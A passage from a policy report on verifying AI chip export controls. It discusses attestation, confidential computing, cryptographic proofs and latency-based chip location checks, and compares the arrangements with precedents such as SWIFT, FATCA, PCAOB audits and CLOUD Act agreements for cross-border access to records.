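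Nvidia offers this through Fleet Intelligence, a free service for monitoring groups of chips. According to Nvidia, its servers check the signed measurements daily or on demand and return a pass or fail. A pass means the chip is genuine and nobody has tampered with its firmware. The result contains no information about who is renting the chip. The service offers attestation only on Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin designs, so it couldn't attest the 4,000 H100s in Frankfurt.

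Nvidia first described its Fleet Intelligence tool as optional. On 30 November 2026, it said it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use it. The tool then covered more than 100,000 chips, and BIS audits use its records, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*.

Fleet Intelligence only partly succeeds in limiting disclosure. Its pass-or-fail answer contains very little information, but the software also streams readings on power, temperature, utilisation and networking to Nvidia. These overlap with the readings that Rahman and Tajdari used to detect training, so a tool for locating chips could also help Nvidia find out what they are doing. Nvidia has published the code that runs on customers' servers, which lets an operator see what data the software sends but not what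 happens to it afterwards.

Nvidia obtains these readings as a supplier, so Article 32 of the Data Act probably doesn't restrict the exchange, and BIS could ask for the records in California.

### Confidential computing

*Confidential computing* keeps a job's data encrypted in memory, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. Before the data is sent, attestation shows which program will receive it.

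Suppose BIS has an unpublished list of suspected front companies. BIS and the provider agree on a short matching program and run it on an attested server in Frankfurt. The provider loads its customer file and BIS loads its list, both encrypted. The program outputs only "match" or "no match", without revealing the customers to BIS or the suspects to the provider.

Heim and colleagues hoped that customers could eventually prove more detailed facts in a similar way, such as whether they ran a particular safety test on a model, but thought this needed more research. Speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since Zhu and colleagues found in 2024 that the H100's confidential mode slowed typical chatbot queries by less than 7%.

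Physical security is the larger problem. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that Nvidia didn't design its confidential computing to resist advanced attacks by people with physical access to the hardware. In October 2025, academic researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract signing keys from supposedly protected servers with equipment costing less than $1,000. A bank that rents a confidential server worries mostly about a curious employee, but an export regulator may suspect the operator, which has the machines in its building for years.

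*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes stronger hardware, called flexHEG. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors the chip and verifies claims about its use. For example, it could confirm the total computation in a training run without revealing the code. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that secure signing on chips would take one to three years to develop and tamper-evident chips one to five. It named the secure processor and the enclosure as the main difficulties for flexHEG. Chips already installed in places such as Johor or Frankfurt would not have this hardware.

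### Cryptographic proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone verify that a statement about secret data is true without seeing the data. The provider first publishes a *commitment*, a short code that fixes the contents of its customer file without revealing them. It then computes a proof that the file follows a rule, for instance that no customer above the threshold has a parent in a listed country. BIS can check the proof without trusting a chip manufacturer or an auditor.

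BIS still has to trust that the file is true, because a provider can produce a valid proof about a false record. The method works best when a source other than the provider has signed the inputs. A company register could sign the headquarters address, and a tamper-resistant meter could sign the chip-hours.

Proofs about a few thousand customer records are practical with existing methods, but proofs about AI computations have required far more computation. In 2024, the zkLLM system took just under 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. A modern chip can run that pass in about a second. At a similar ratio, proving a 60-day training run would be infeasible.

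Re-running samples takes much less computing. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that developers save snapshots of a model during training and commit to them, so that an inspector could later repeat parts of the run. The start-up's 60 days contain 86,400 one-minute segments. If it had falsified 5% of them, an auditor who re-ran 60 at random would have a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding at least one, using the equivalent of one hour on the cluster. The auditor would have to see the code and data, but could do so in Frankfurt. Re-runs of honest training may differ slightly from the original because chips can add numbers in a different order, so the auditor has to allow a margin of error, which a cheat might exploit.

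### Locating chips by signal delay

An export regulator may only want to know whether a chip is still in a country where it is allowed to be. To check this, a *landmark* server in a known place sends the chip a random number and times its signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, and a round trip covers the distance twice. If the reply takes 6 milliseconds, the chip can be no further away than:

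6 ms ÷ 2 × 200 km per ms = 600 km

If the landmark is in Singapore, this rules out China, whose nearest province, Hainan, is almost 2,000 km away. Even if the operator had used radio, which travels about 300 km per millisecond, the limit would be only 900 km.

But the 600 km circle includes Singapore, most of peninsular Malaysia, part of Indonesia and the southern tip of Thailand, four of the five countries the November rule singles out. Johor is only 25 km from Singapore, which adds a quarter of a millisecond to the round trip, and ordinary network delays can easily hide that. The check therefore shows that the chip hasn't gone to China, but not whether Singaporean or Malaysian law applies to the records about it. A landmark next to the data centre could locate the chip more precisely, if the host allowed one there and the chip could sign its reply almost instantly.

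Distance limits calculated from measured network delays can be much larger than the true distances. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) uses timings between Japanese and Chinese cities. A signal from Tokyo took 4.665 milliseconds to reach Osaka, one way, which limits the distance to 933 km and excludes China. A signal from Shanghai took 24.24 milliseconds, which gives a limit of 4,848 km, several times the true distance. This second result would give a regulator reason to investigate, but not to conclude that the chip was in China.

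Chips in permitted places can also fail a location check. When IAPS experimented with real timings and the stricter limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum, it judged that these chips might fail more than half the time. If each failure led to a request for customer records, a check meant to reduce disclosure could increase it.

Several landmarks narrow the area, since the chip must lie where all their circles overlap. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) applies this to rented chips when the verifier doesn't trust the provider's stated location. In one test, a single probe out of the 169 that responded gave a physically impossible timing because its registered location was wrong, and the method discarded it.

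An operator can evade the check in several ways. It can delay the chip's replies to make the location less precise, although late replies also fail to show that the chip is outside China. Private fibre can make a chip seem nearer than it is. Someone who controls the landmarks can falsify the timings, and IAPS cites research in which gaining control of a third of the landmarks shifted the apparent location by about 700 km. An operator could also move the chip and leave behind a decoy that uses the chip's stolen key.

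Tee and Happel tried to defeat decoys by identifying each chip from small manufacturing differences instead of a stored key. They ran a short program in which parts of the chip race each other, and used the order they finish in as a fingerprint. Over 480 runs on 24 H200 chips, they identified the right chip 98.8% of the time from one run and every time when they used the better of two runs. They acknowledge that the method needs tests on more chips, at different temperatures and against determined attackers. Timing may be the hardest problem, because each run takes about 2.9 seconds and a 1% variation adds 29 milliseconds, equivalent to 2,900 km of distance.

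The basic system is cheap. It would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total, plus less than $1 million for the firmware update, according to an estimate in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence already combines signal delays with other readings to estimate where chips are.

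Industry has disagreed about whether a legal requirement would be feasible. In March 2026, the American chipmakers' association called the tracking rules in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Nvidia's decision to make its own tool compulsory for many foreign customers supports Foster's account, at least for a rough check on newer chips.

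Avellar and Grunewald also suggest a method that needs no network. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. This reveals no customer records, but a host government may dislike it more than a software check, since companies on its territory would have to hand over equipment to foreign officials on demand.

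### What the methods change in law

Some of these methods keep personal data from crossing the border, while others reduce how much of it crosses or protect information that was never personal. The table assumes the records start in Frankfurt.

| Method | What BIS receives | Does BIS receive personal data? |
|---|---|---|
| Bands | A company and a range | Usually not, but exact chip-hours weren't personal either |
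| Reports above a threshold | Files on large customers | Yes, if the files name people, though fewer of them |
| Local auditor | A yes or no | Not unless the question is about a person |
| Code for a company | A code and a total | Usually not |
| Code for a person | A code | Probably, if BIS can have it opened |
| Attestation and location checks | A chip's identity, state and distance | Usually not |
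| Confidential computing or proofs | An agreed output or statement | Depends on what it says |

Reporting ranges instead of exact figures reveals less about a customer's business, which helps with the Data Act and trade secrets but does not address a provider's concerns about the GDPR. Reporting only customers above a threshold removes small customers from the file, but the directors of large customers keep the same rights over their names.

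A yes-or-no answer can also be personal data. If BIS asks whether a named woman owns shares in a customer, the answer is information about her, while a question about whether the customer has a Chinese parent company concerns a business.

Codes that stand in for individuals' names are the hardest case. An overseer wants a court to be able to reveal whom a code refers to, but under *Breyer* and *EDPS v SRB*, a code is probably personal data for BIS if BIS can have the person identified through a German court. Making the code permanently anonymous would solve the legal problem, but BIS could then not find the person behind a suspicious total.

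The auditor or matching program still uses names inside Germany, so the provider needs a legal ground under Article 6 of the GDPR even though no names leave the EU. If the provider ran the program in Virginia, uploading the file would probably be a transfer even with encryption.

Sending less data does less to satisfy laws that forbid cooperation with foreign authorities. Even a one-word answer can be evidence under France's blocking statute, and an auditor in Zurich who examined logs for BIS could breach Switzerland's Article 271 no matter how little she reported. In those countries, the provider needs to get the host government's permission as well as limit what it sends.

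### Chips that report to a foreign state

A host government such as Malaysia's can object that it is an intrusion for a chip on its territory to prove its location to Washington, even if the chip sends no customer data. China has already questioned Nvidia about alleged backdoors. IAPS argues that location checks would only let owners prove claims about their chips and wouldn't allow invasive, unilateral monitoring.

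That reply is weaker when owners can't realistically refuse. A foreign neocloud that declines to install Fleet Intelligence presumably risks its supply of Nvidia chips. Published proposals also give hosts reason to worry that a reporting feature could come to be used to shut chips down. IAPS itself discusses disabling or slowing chips that fail to verify their location, and the second processor in a flexHEG design could enforce rules as well as monitor compliance.

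*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) recommends open-source hardware because there may be no organisation that every country would trust to inspect its AI work closely. With an open design, Malaysian engineers could confirm that the location function can't read a customer's data or stop the chip. They would also need to verify that the chips in Johor match the design, which could mean taking some apart. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers having countries develop a new design together or use redundant designs, so that no country has to rely on another's hardware alone.

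Who holds the keys matters at least as much as the technical design. Malaysia could run the landmark servers, receive the signed replies and tell BIS only how many chips had failed the check. Firmware updates could also require both Nvidia's signature and a Malaysian one, so that nobody in the United States could add an off switch alone. The drawback for BIS is that it would rely on a host government for its evidence, and it suspects some host governments of tolerating evasion. BIS could reduce that risk by requiring the original signed replies for a random sample of chips.

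Buyers may settle some of this themselves. Transformer reports concern that compulsory tracking could drive foreign customers towards Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Companies that need Nvidia chips soon may be more willing to accept it. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that an executive at an American server company with customers in Malaysia said his firm would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped to get approval. Even so, the Malaysian government could still insist on holding a key. The two governments would then have to agree what happens when one of them refuses to sign an update that the other considers urgent.

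## Agreements that settled similar conflicts over banking, tax, audit and criminal evidence

Governments have already negotiated over who may refuse whose requests for payment messages, bank account details, auditors' files and emails. In each case, one state wanted records that a company held under another state's privacy or secrecy laws.

### Payment messages and the SWIFT agreement

SWIFT is a bank-owned Belgian cooperative that carries the messages banks send each other about international payments. It used to keep copies of every message at two centres, one in the Netherlands and one in Virginia. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury served subpoenas on the Virginia centre and searched the messages for signs of terrorist financing. American newspapers exposed the programme in June 2006.

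SWIFT was in much the same position as the provider in Frankfurt, because its American office had to obey subpoenas and EU law protected its European data. Belgium's privacy regulator found in September 2006 that SWIFT had broken the law, and the EU's national regulators jointly reached a similar conclusion two months later. The Belgian regulator closed the case in 2008 without a penalty, after SWIFT changed its practices and the Treasury made written promises about how it would use the data.

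At the end of 2009, SWIFT opened a centre in Switzerland and stopped storing messages from within Europe in Virginia, so the US Treasury could no longer obtain them with a subpoena. EU governments signed a temporary agreement to continue the transfers, but the European Parliament rejected it in February 2010. A revised agreement entered into force on 1 August 2010 (European Commission, 2022), six months after the Parliament's vote and four years after the Treasury's access was exposed.

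Under the agreement, the Treasury sends a copy of each request to Europol, the EU's police agency. Europol checks that the request identifies the data, explains why the Treasury needs them and is as narrow as possible. SWIFT may not hand anything over until Europol approves the request, which then binds SWIFT in the EU as well as in the United States. The Treasury may search for a person only if it already has reason to link that person to terrorism. Independent overseers, including one the EU appoints, can block a search. The Treasury must delete unextracted data within five years, and Europeans can ask to see or correct their data through their national data protection authority. Joint teams that include two European data protection authorities regularly review the arrangement.

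The Treasury's searches produced 70,991 investigative leads for Europeans from 2016 to 2018, up from 8,998 in the previous review period, according to EU Reporter. They produced more than 58,000 from 2019 to 2021, according to Agence Europe's *Terrorist Finance Tracking, Commission “broadly” satisfied with EU-US agreement*. A lead is information that investigators can follow up, so these figures do not measure attacks prevented or convictions obtained. The Commission was "broadly satisfied" with how the agreement was working, but its assessment relied on information from the Treasury and Europol.

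In March 2011, the data protection body that supervised Europol reported that Europol had approved the Treasury's first written requests even though they were too vague to verify. Europol also receives leads from the programme, which gives it a reason to approve requests.

A similar agreement on compute records would satisfy Article 48 of the GDPR and could be much less intrusive than the SWIFT agreement. SWIFT sends the Treasury data in bulk because it can't search its messages for one suspect, while a compute provider can easily find one customer's file and leave the others alone.

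### Tax reporting through the local authority

The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which Congress passed in 2010, requires banks around the world to report accounts held by American taxpayers to the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Banks that don't take part face a 30% withholding tax on certain payments from the United States. Some governments protested that their privacy laws barred banks from reporting directly to American authorities, according to International Tax Review's *US opens FATCA implementation to the world*. In February 2012 the US Treasury and five other governments said they were working on a solution, and the Treasury published a model agreement that July.

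The IRS's *FATCA information for governments* now describes two models of agreement. Under Model 1, banks identify American accounts and report them to their own country's tax authority, which automatically passes the information to the IRS. Under Model 2, the partner government tells its banks to report directly to the IRS. If holders of older accounts don't consent, the banks report only totals for those accounts, and the IRS can then make a "group request" to the partner government for details.

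Model 1 places each bank under a legal obligation to report under its own country's law, an obligation the Frankfurt provider lacks. Model 2 would also suit compute records in some countries. For example, providers could report the total chip-hours of customers who refused to be named, and BIS could ask the host government about those customers only if the total was large.

Governments that sign a reciprocal Model 1 agreement also complete a workbook on how they keep data safe, which includes the United States' own answers to the same questions. The exchange has been uneven, because the United States generally does not send its partners the account balances that they send to the IRS.

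### European rulings on FATCA transfers

Belgium signed a Model 1 agreement in April 2014 and passed the law to carry it out in December 2015. Its data protection authority has twice ruled against the transfers. The complainant, a Belgian resident, was an American citizen only because he had been born in the United States. In 2020 his bank asked him to complete an American form and warned that it would treat him as American if he didn't. He and an association of such "accidental Americans" complained that December.

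The authority prohibited the transfers in 2023, but a Brussels court annulled that decision because the authority had not given adequate reasons. A new panel reached much the same view of the law in April 2025. Freshfields' *Belgian DPA's new FATCA ruling adds pressure on EU-US data transfers* summarises what it found wrong with the agreement:

- It covers American account holders whether or not they show any sign of tax evasion.
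- It sets no limit on how long the IRS may keep the data.
- It gives people no enforceable right to see or correct what the IRS holds.
- It requires annual transfers on a large scale, which the GDPR's exceptions do not allow.

The Belgian Data Protection Authority's *Décision quant au fond 79/2025* (2025) gave the finance ministry a year to comply. It explains that the panel chose not to ban the transfers because Belgium had made an international commitment. EY's *Belgium* described a stricter outcome, telling clients that the transfers would be prohibited from 26 April 2026 unless Belgium brought them into line with the GDPR. The Belgian state appealed again. In December 2025 the Brussels court referred 13 questions to the EU's Court of Justice, according to the Belgian Data Protection Authority's *FATCA* (2025).

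Most other European authorities and courts that have considered similar agreements have accepted them. France's highest administrative court did so in January 2024 and a Luxembourg court in December 2024. A Dutch court let the transfers continue in July 2025, according to Greenback's *FATCA in Europe* (2026). The French and Luxembourg courts relied on Article 96 of the GDPR, which preserves international agreements made before 24 May 2016 if they complied with EU law at the time. Article 96 would not cover a new agreement on compute records, so that agreement would have to meet the GDPR's current standards.

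The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-804/25, Autorité de protection des données* (2026) lists the questions before the Court. They include which safeguards a treaty must spell out, whether the public-interest exception in Article 49 can support automatic transfers, whether it matters how much data the other country sends back, and whether the EU-US Data Privacy Framework covers transfers made for tax purposes. The answers would apply to almost any agreement that regularly sent names to BIS. The case was still pending in November 2026. References to the Court took an average of 16.9 months in 2025. At that pace the Court would rule around May 2027, although a case with 13 questions may well take longer.

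EU governments would like to protect tax exchanges whatever the Court decides. In March, Germany insisted that automatic exchange with other countries had to continue (Council of the EU, *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B*, 2026). A June note suggested a small amendment to Article 49 and an explanatory recital (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). According to Greenback, the negotiating position the governments adopted in October leaves Article 49 unchanged and only adds a recital. The recital states that transfers for important reasons of public interest may be repeated if the public interest requires it, and gives tax exchange as an example.

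If the recital remains in the text after talks with the Parliament, supporters of compute reporting could argue that export control is another such interest. They would still need EU or national law that recognised that interest, and a recital cannot make a transfer lawful if the Court rules that it is unlawful.

Compute reporting would involve far fewer people than FATCA, and most of the records would describe companies. But a threshold of 759 H100s would select customers by size, just as FATCA selects people by nationality, without requiring any suspicion of wrongdoing. The Belgian panel's reasoning would therefore be a serious obstacle to reporting individual owners' names every month.

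### Audit inspections in China

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges, including foreign firms. To check an audit, its inspectors read the *work papers*, the auditor's record of what it examined and concluded. Chinese authorities obstructed access to these papers for more than a decade, according to JD Supra's *U.S. and China Sign Statement of Protocol on China-Based Audit Firms Inspection*. The authorities cited state secrecy and sovereignty, and a host might refuse to let BIS inspect a data centre on the same grounds.

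Congress ended the deadlock with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020. The Act required the PCAOB to decide each year whether it had full access in a country. After three consecutive years without access, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, would ban trading in companies that used auditors there. Congress shortened the period to two years in December 2022.

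American and Chinese regulators signed a protocol on audit inspections in August 2022. Vedder Price's *PCAOB Issues New HFCA Act Determination Report* explains that the protocol let the PCAOB choose which firms to inspect, see complete work papers, and interview and take testimony from the auditors' staff. But China's securities regulator said that American inspectors would obtain the papers through Chinese regulators, who would also take part in interviews. Inspectors could read but not copy papers with certain sensitive details, such as personal information.

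The PCAOB tested the arrangement from September to November 2022 and announced in December that it had complete access. It said this was "only possible because of the leverage Congress created", according to Compliance Week's *PCAOB announces ‘complete access’ to audit papers of Chinese firms*. The dispute had lasted more than ten years, but was settled about two years after China faced a deadline and the possible delisting of hundreds of its companies.

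Gensler, who then chaired the SEC, said that with this access inspectors had found numerous deficiencies at the Chinese and Hong Kong firms, as they had in other countries in the first year of inspections. The PCAOB's *All International Updates* records the first published reports on these firms in May 2023 and fines totalling $7.9 million for three China-based firms and four individuals that November.

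American officials have since become less confident. In February 2026 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, told senators that the PCAOB's new members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland, 2026, *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*). Bloomberg Tax's *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins* (2026) reports that he wanted to know whether competent auditors had "robust access". Inspection rights evidently need repeated testing, which the annual determination provides.

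Compute overseers could adopt the rule that inspectors may read sensitive papers but not copy them. If Malaysia agreed, BIS staff could read a customer file in Johor and take away only their conclusions. This would be less useful in Frankfurt, because under the GDPR access alone counts as disclosure. BIS's power to refuse chips is also a close equivalent of the threat of a trading ban.

### Audit papers in the European Union

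European governments had privacy concerns about the same American inspections and settled them through their own audit regulators. Under a 2006 EU directive, a national regulator may share audit papers with a foreign counterpart if the European Commission has found the counterpart adequate and the two regulators have a working arrangement. The national regulator may refuse a request if granting it would harm its country's sovereignty, security or public order.

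The GDPR allows two public authorities to exchange personal data under an *administrative arrangement*, which need not be a binding treaty. The arrangement must also give individuals effective rights, and a data protection authority must approve it. In February 2021, the EDPB gave its opinion on a draft arrangement between the French audit regulator and the PCAOB. The draft limited what the PCAOB could use the data for and who it could share them with, and it let individuals have complaints reviewed.

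This route is slow because each country negotiates separately. The PCAOB announced a protocol with Cyprus's audit regulator in December 2025, 19 years after the directive. But the route is probably the best European precedent for regular exchanges between BIS and a national export control office, because it covers ordinary supervision and does not require suspicion of a crime. Germany would still need a law requiring compute providers to report to its export control office.

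### Mutual legal assistance

Prosecutors have traditionally obtained evidence from abroad under *mutual legal assistance treaties*. An American prosecutor asks the Justice Department, which sends the request to the other country's justice ministry or a similar office. That office checks the request and passes it to local prosecutors, who obtain a court order if they need one. The company holding the evidence therefore answers an order from its own country, and the evidence comes back by the same route. The other country can refuse if helping would harm its sovereignty or security.

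The process can take many months, as *United States and United Kingdom Sign the First Bilateral Agreement* notes. A White House review group estimated in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer foreign requests. If BIS waited that long for the Berlin start-up's file, the start-up's 60-day rental would end well before the file arrived.

BIS could use this route in some cases even though it is a regulator. The EU-US agreement on legal assistance, in force since 2010, also covers administrative authorities that are investigating conduct with a view to prosecuting it or referring it to prosecutors. It excludes matters in which the authority expects neither. An investigation into whether a blacklisted company is behind the start-up would probably qualify, but a request for a monthly list of large customers would not.

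### CLOUD Act agreements

The delays were worst for foreign police, because American companies hold so much of the world's email. American law barred these companies from giving foreign authorities certain user data without an American court order, even when the crime and the suspects were entirely foreign, as CSIS's *Untapping the Full Potential of CLOUD Act Agreements* explains. The CLOUD Act lets the US government lift this bar for countries that sign an *executive agreement* and meet standards on human rights and the rule of law. Police in each country can then send orders directly to companies in the other.

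The United Kingdom signed the first agreement in October 2019, and it took effect three years later. Australia's took effect in January 2024. The US Justice Department began talks with Canada on a third in 2022.

The British agreement covers only serious crimes, meaning those with a maximum prison term of at least three years, according to Nextgov's *US, UK reach CLOUD Act agreement* (2019). Neither country may use it to target the other's residents, and the United States needs British permission before using the evidence in a death-penalty case. An office in the requesting country reviews each order. The host government does not, whereas Europol checks the Treasury's requests. In the United States, a Justice Department team certifies orders and sends them directly to British companies, according to the US Department of Justice's *Landmark US-UK Data Access Agreement*. A company can object,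 first to the requesting country's office and then to its own government, which can decide that the agreement does not apply.

The British have used the agreement far more than the Americans. *First Insights Into the U.S.-U.K. CLOUD Act Agreement* (Salgado, 2025) reports that by October 2024 the British had sent 20,142 requests to American companies, and the Americans had sent 63 to British ones. Over 99.8% of the British requests were made under the country's surveillance law, mostly to intercept communications, and only 37 were orders for stored data. The British government said the agreement had contributed to 368 arrests and the seizure of 3.5 tons of drugs in the first half of 2024. Salgado, formerly Google's director of law enforcement and information security, points out that the Justice Department's report does not show how many requests produced anything useful. When the department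 renews the Australian agreement, it will have to report to Congress on that one too.

Some British companies were reluctant to answer American requests because they feared liability under British data protection law, even though the agreement was meant to allow disclosure. Parliament has since named the agreement in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 as a basis for using personal data. Compute providers would probably have the same fear, so a treaty on compute records should come with a domestic law that clearly specifies what they may disclose.

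The ban on targeting residents would seriously limit the agreement's use in compute oversight. Suppose a British provider rents a cluster in London to a London start-up that BIS suspects of being a front. The start-up is a British company, so the United States could not target it under the agreement. US prosecutors could use the agreement against a customer based in China if they were investigating a crime.

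The three-year test is easier to meet. Wilful breaches of US export rules carry up to 20 years in prison, so a criminal case about smuggled or unlawfully rented chips would count as serious. But an order has to concern a serious crime, and a provider's monthly report on lawful customers is not evidence of one. Changing the list of crimes would not fix this, because routine reporting is meant to tell a regulator about customers before anyone suspects them.

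### The British order to Apple

The agreement removed an American legal barrier to handing over data, but encryption could still prevent access. In early 2025, the press reported that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted iPhone backups worldwide. In response, Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British customers.

The US Director of National Intelligence said in August 2025 that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. By October the press had reported a new order, limited to British users' data.

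Salgado argues that Congress hoped these agreements would discourage such laws, and that they haven't. He wants future agreements to bar each party from imposing surveillance duties on the other's companies, including orders to weaken security, and to let a party suspend the agreement if the other breaks this promise. Host countries might want a similar clause from the United States. An agreement under which Malaysia lets BIS see customer records would be worth much less to Malaysia if the United States could separately require Nvidia to add remote shutdown to chips already in Johor.

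### Talks between the EU and the United States

The EU and the United States opened talks on an agreement about electronic evidence in September 2019. The talks made little progress while the EU worked on its own rules for cross-border orders within Europe, and they resumed in 2023. Those rules have applied since August 2026, which removes one reason for delay. In June 2025, Britain and Australia were still the only countries that had such agreements with the United States (Salgado, 2025, *Witness Statement of Richard Salgado and Exhibits*).

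One difficulty is that the EU wants a single agreement covering all its members, while the CLOUD Act was written for agreements with individual governments, whose courts and police the US government can assess. Another is that the EU's Court of Justice would probably examine any agreement as closely as it examined the Commission's data-transfer schemes.

An agreement would help the Frankfurt provider only a little. It could let the provider use the CLOUD Act's own procedure for objecting to American orders, but not when the orders seek login records or the start-up's ownership file.

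### Why the overseeing states accepted limits

The table compares the arrangements by how they treat a single request or file.

| Arrangement | Who collects the records | Who checks the request | Who may refuse | Redress for individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWIFT agreement | SWIFT | Europol, then overseers of each search | Europol; overseers can block a search | Access and correction through a national authority; US courts |
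| FATCA Model 1 | Banks, for the local tax authority | Nobody case by case | Nobody case by case | Against the local tax authority; little against the IRS |
| China audit protocol | Audit firms | PCAOB chooses what to inspect | China in practice, at the risk of a trading ban | No specific procedure |
| EU audit arrangements | Audit firms, through the national regulator | National regulator | National regulator | Complaint and review under the arrangement |
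| Mutual legal assistance | Local police or prosecutors | Host's justice authorities and often a court | Host state | Usually local courts |
| CLOUD Act agreements | Service provider | Requesting state's own office | Host state, if the provider objects | Mainly the requesting state's courts |

The Treasury accepted Europol's checks only after SWIFT had moved the data out of the Treasury's reach and the European Parliament had shown that it would veto a weak agreement. The IRS could punish foreign banks for not reporting, but many could not report without breaking their own countries' laws, and penalising so many banks would have hurt American markets too. It got the data with less trouble by having banks report through local tax authorities. Britain promised not to target people in the United States because American law would otherwise have kept blocking its police.

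The United States conceded much less to China over audits. Chinese companies wanted access to American investors, and Chinese officials had nothing of similar value to withhold.

BIS's bargaining position on compute records depends on who owns the provider. BIS can already order the Frankfurt provider's American headquarters to produce the file, much as the Treasury could subpoena SWIFT's records in Virginia before 2009, so it has little need to let a German office check its requests. It would not have that option with a French-owned provider that has no American business, just as the Treasury lost it when SWIFT moved data to Switzerland. But BIS can still refuse the French provider its next shipment of chips, whereas the Treasury had no product that SWIFT needed.

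## Cooperation arrangements for AI computing, with a worked case

BIS now mostly uses its power over chip supplies to bargain with one operator at a time. It could also share some of its authority with host governments or an international body.

### Licence conditions for a single operator

When BIS licenses a shipment of chips, it can attach conditions. The operator might have to list its large customers, exclude certain remote users or admit an auditor. These conditions give BIS leverage even over companies that American courts can't reach.

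The conditions bind only the operator. Its customers' directors haven't agreed to anything, and the GDPR, the Data Act and the blocking statutes apply as before. Host governments can fairly object that BIS has arranged supervision of a site on their territory without involving them. They may not know the terms, because US law generally keeps licence information confidential.

### Approving an operator in advance

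A *validated end user* is a foreign company that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has examined and approved, so that suppliers can ship controlled goods to it without a separate licence each time. In October 2024 BIS opened this status to data centres, through what it described as a streamlined process subject to security conditions. The Diffusion Rule revised the data centre scheme three months later. The November 2026 rule removed most of the Diffusion Rule, but the original version of the scheme should survive because it predates the Diffusion Rule.

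Approval from BIS requires a company to accept on-site reviews by American officials, but the company can't consent on behalf of its government. In Zurich, for example, the inspector would still need Swiss permission. Laws restricting disclosure are a smaller problem, since the 2024 scheme excused operators from listing customers where the law prohibited it.

Small operators would object to the cost of qualifying, and host governments would object that BIS can withdraw the status. In August 2025, BIS announced it would do so for Samsung's and SK Hynix's chip factories in China.

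### Terms between governments

The United States has taken cooperation furthest with the United Arab Emirates. In May 2025 the two governments announced a partnership that included a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and the UAE promised to bring its security rules closer to American ones. That November the Commerce Department authorised G42, an Emirati AI company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to each buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips or their equivalent. It made both approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but didn't publish the requirements.

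In July 2026 BIS dropped the licence requirement for the UAE government and for approved companies, including G42 and the local subsidiaries of American firms such as Amazon (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips*). The UAE became the first Arab country in export group A:5, which *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata) describes as America's trusted status. Saudi Arabia signed its own AI partnership with the United States in November 2025, but the November 2026 rule restored licence requirements for a set of countries that has long included Saudi Arabia.

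Neither Gulf agreement has public terms on who may inspect the data centres or see their customer lists. Freifeld reports three reasons for the UAE's upgrade: its help against Iran, its trade with the United States and its investments there, which exceed $1 trillion. None concerns how well the UAE supervises its data centres. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, found it unclear what the United States got in return. Private terms may exist, but a Malaysian official who wants the same treatment can't learn from the public documents what monitoring Malaysia would have to offer.

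The UAE's new status also doesn't determine who may rent the chips. Morrison Foerster says the November rule on Chinese-owned customers applies worldwide, so it appears to cover Abu Dhabi too. Even if each of G42's 35,000 chips counted as no more than a B200, they would total 1.26 billion TPP. G42 would cross the 12,000,000 TPP threshold by renting about 1% of them to such customers.

Such an agreement removes the host's complaint that Washington acted without its consent and can secure the host's supply of chips. It does little to protect a customer's directors unless it includes rules about their data. Security-minded members of Congress may think the terms too generous, and other host governments will ask why theirs are worse.

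A looser agreement, the San Francisco Declaration, followed in November 2026. It came out of Pax Silica, a US-led group that aims to secure the AI supply chain. The declaration seeks to curb the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology, and its ten signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and Britain, according to *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026). On 16 November, the day that article appeared, BIS filed the rule that lists Singapore among five countries with a high risk of diversion, so signing evidently didn't earn Singapore an exemption. No EU country signed, so the declaration doesn't help in Frankfurt. China objects to the approach, and Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) called the group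 an "exclusive small circle".

### Collection by the host's regulator

A host government can collect the records under its own law and pass on what the overseeing state needs. FATCA works this way in most countries, and so do the European audit arrangements. With *mutual recognition*, BIS would also accept the host's customer checks in place of its own.

This arrangement removes more legal conflicts than any in which BIS collects the records itself. The provider answers to a local authority under local law, no foreign official works in the host country, and the two governments can agree in advance on which data may cross the border.

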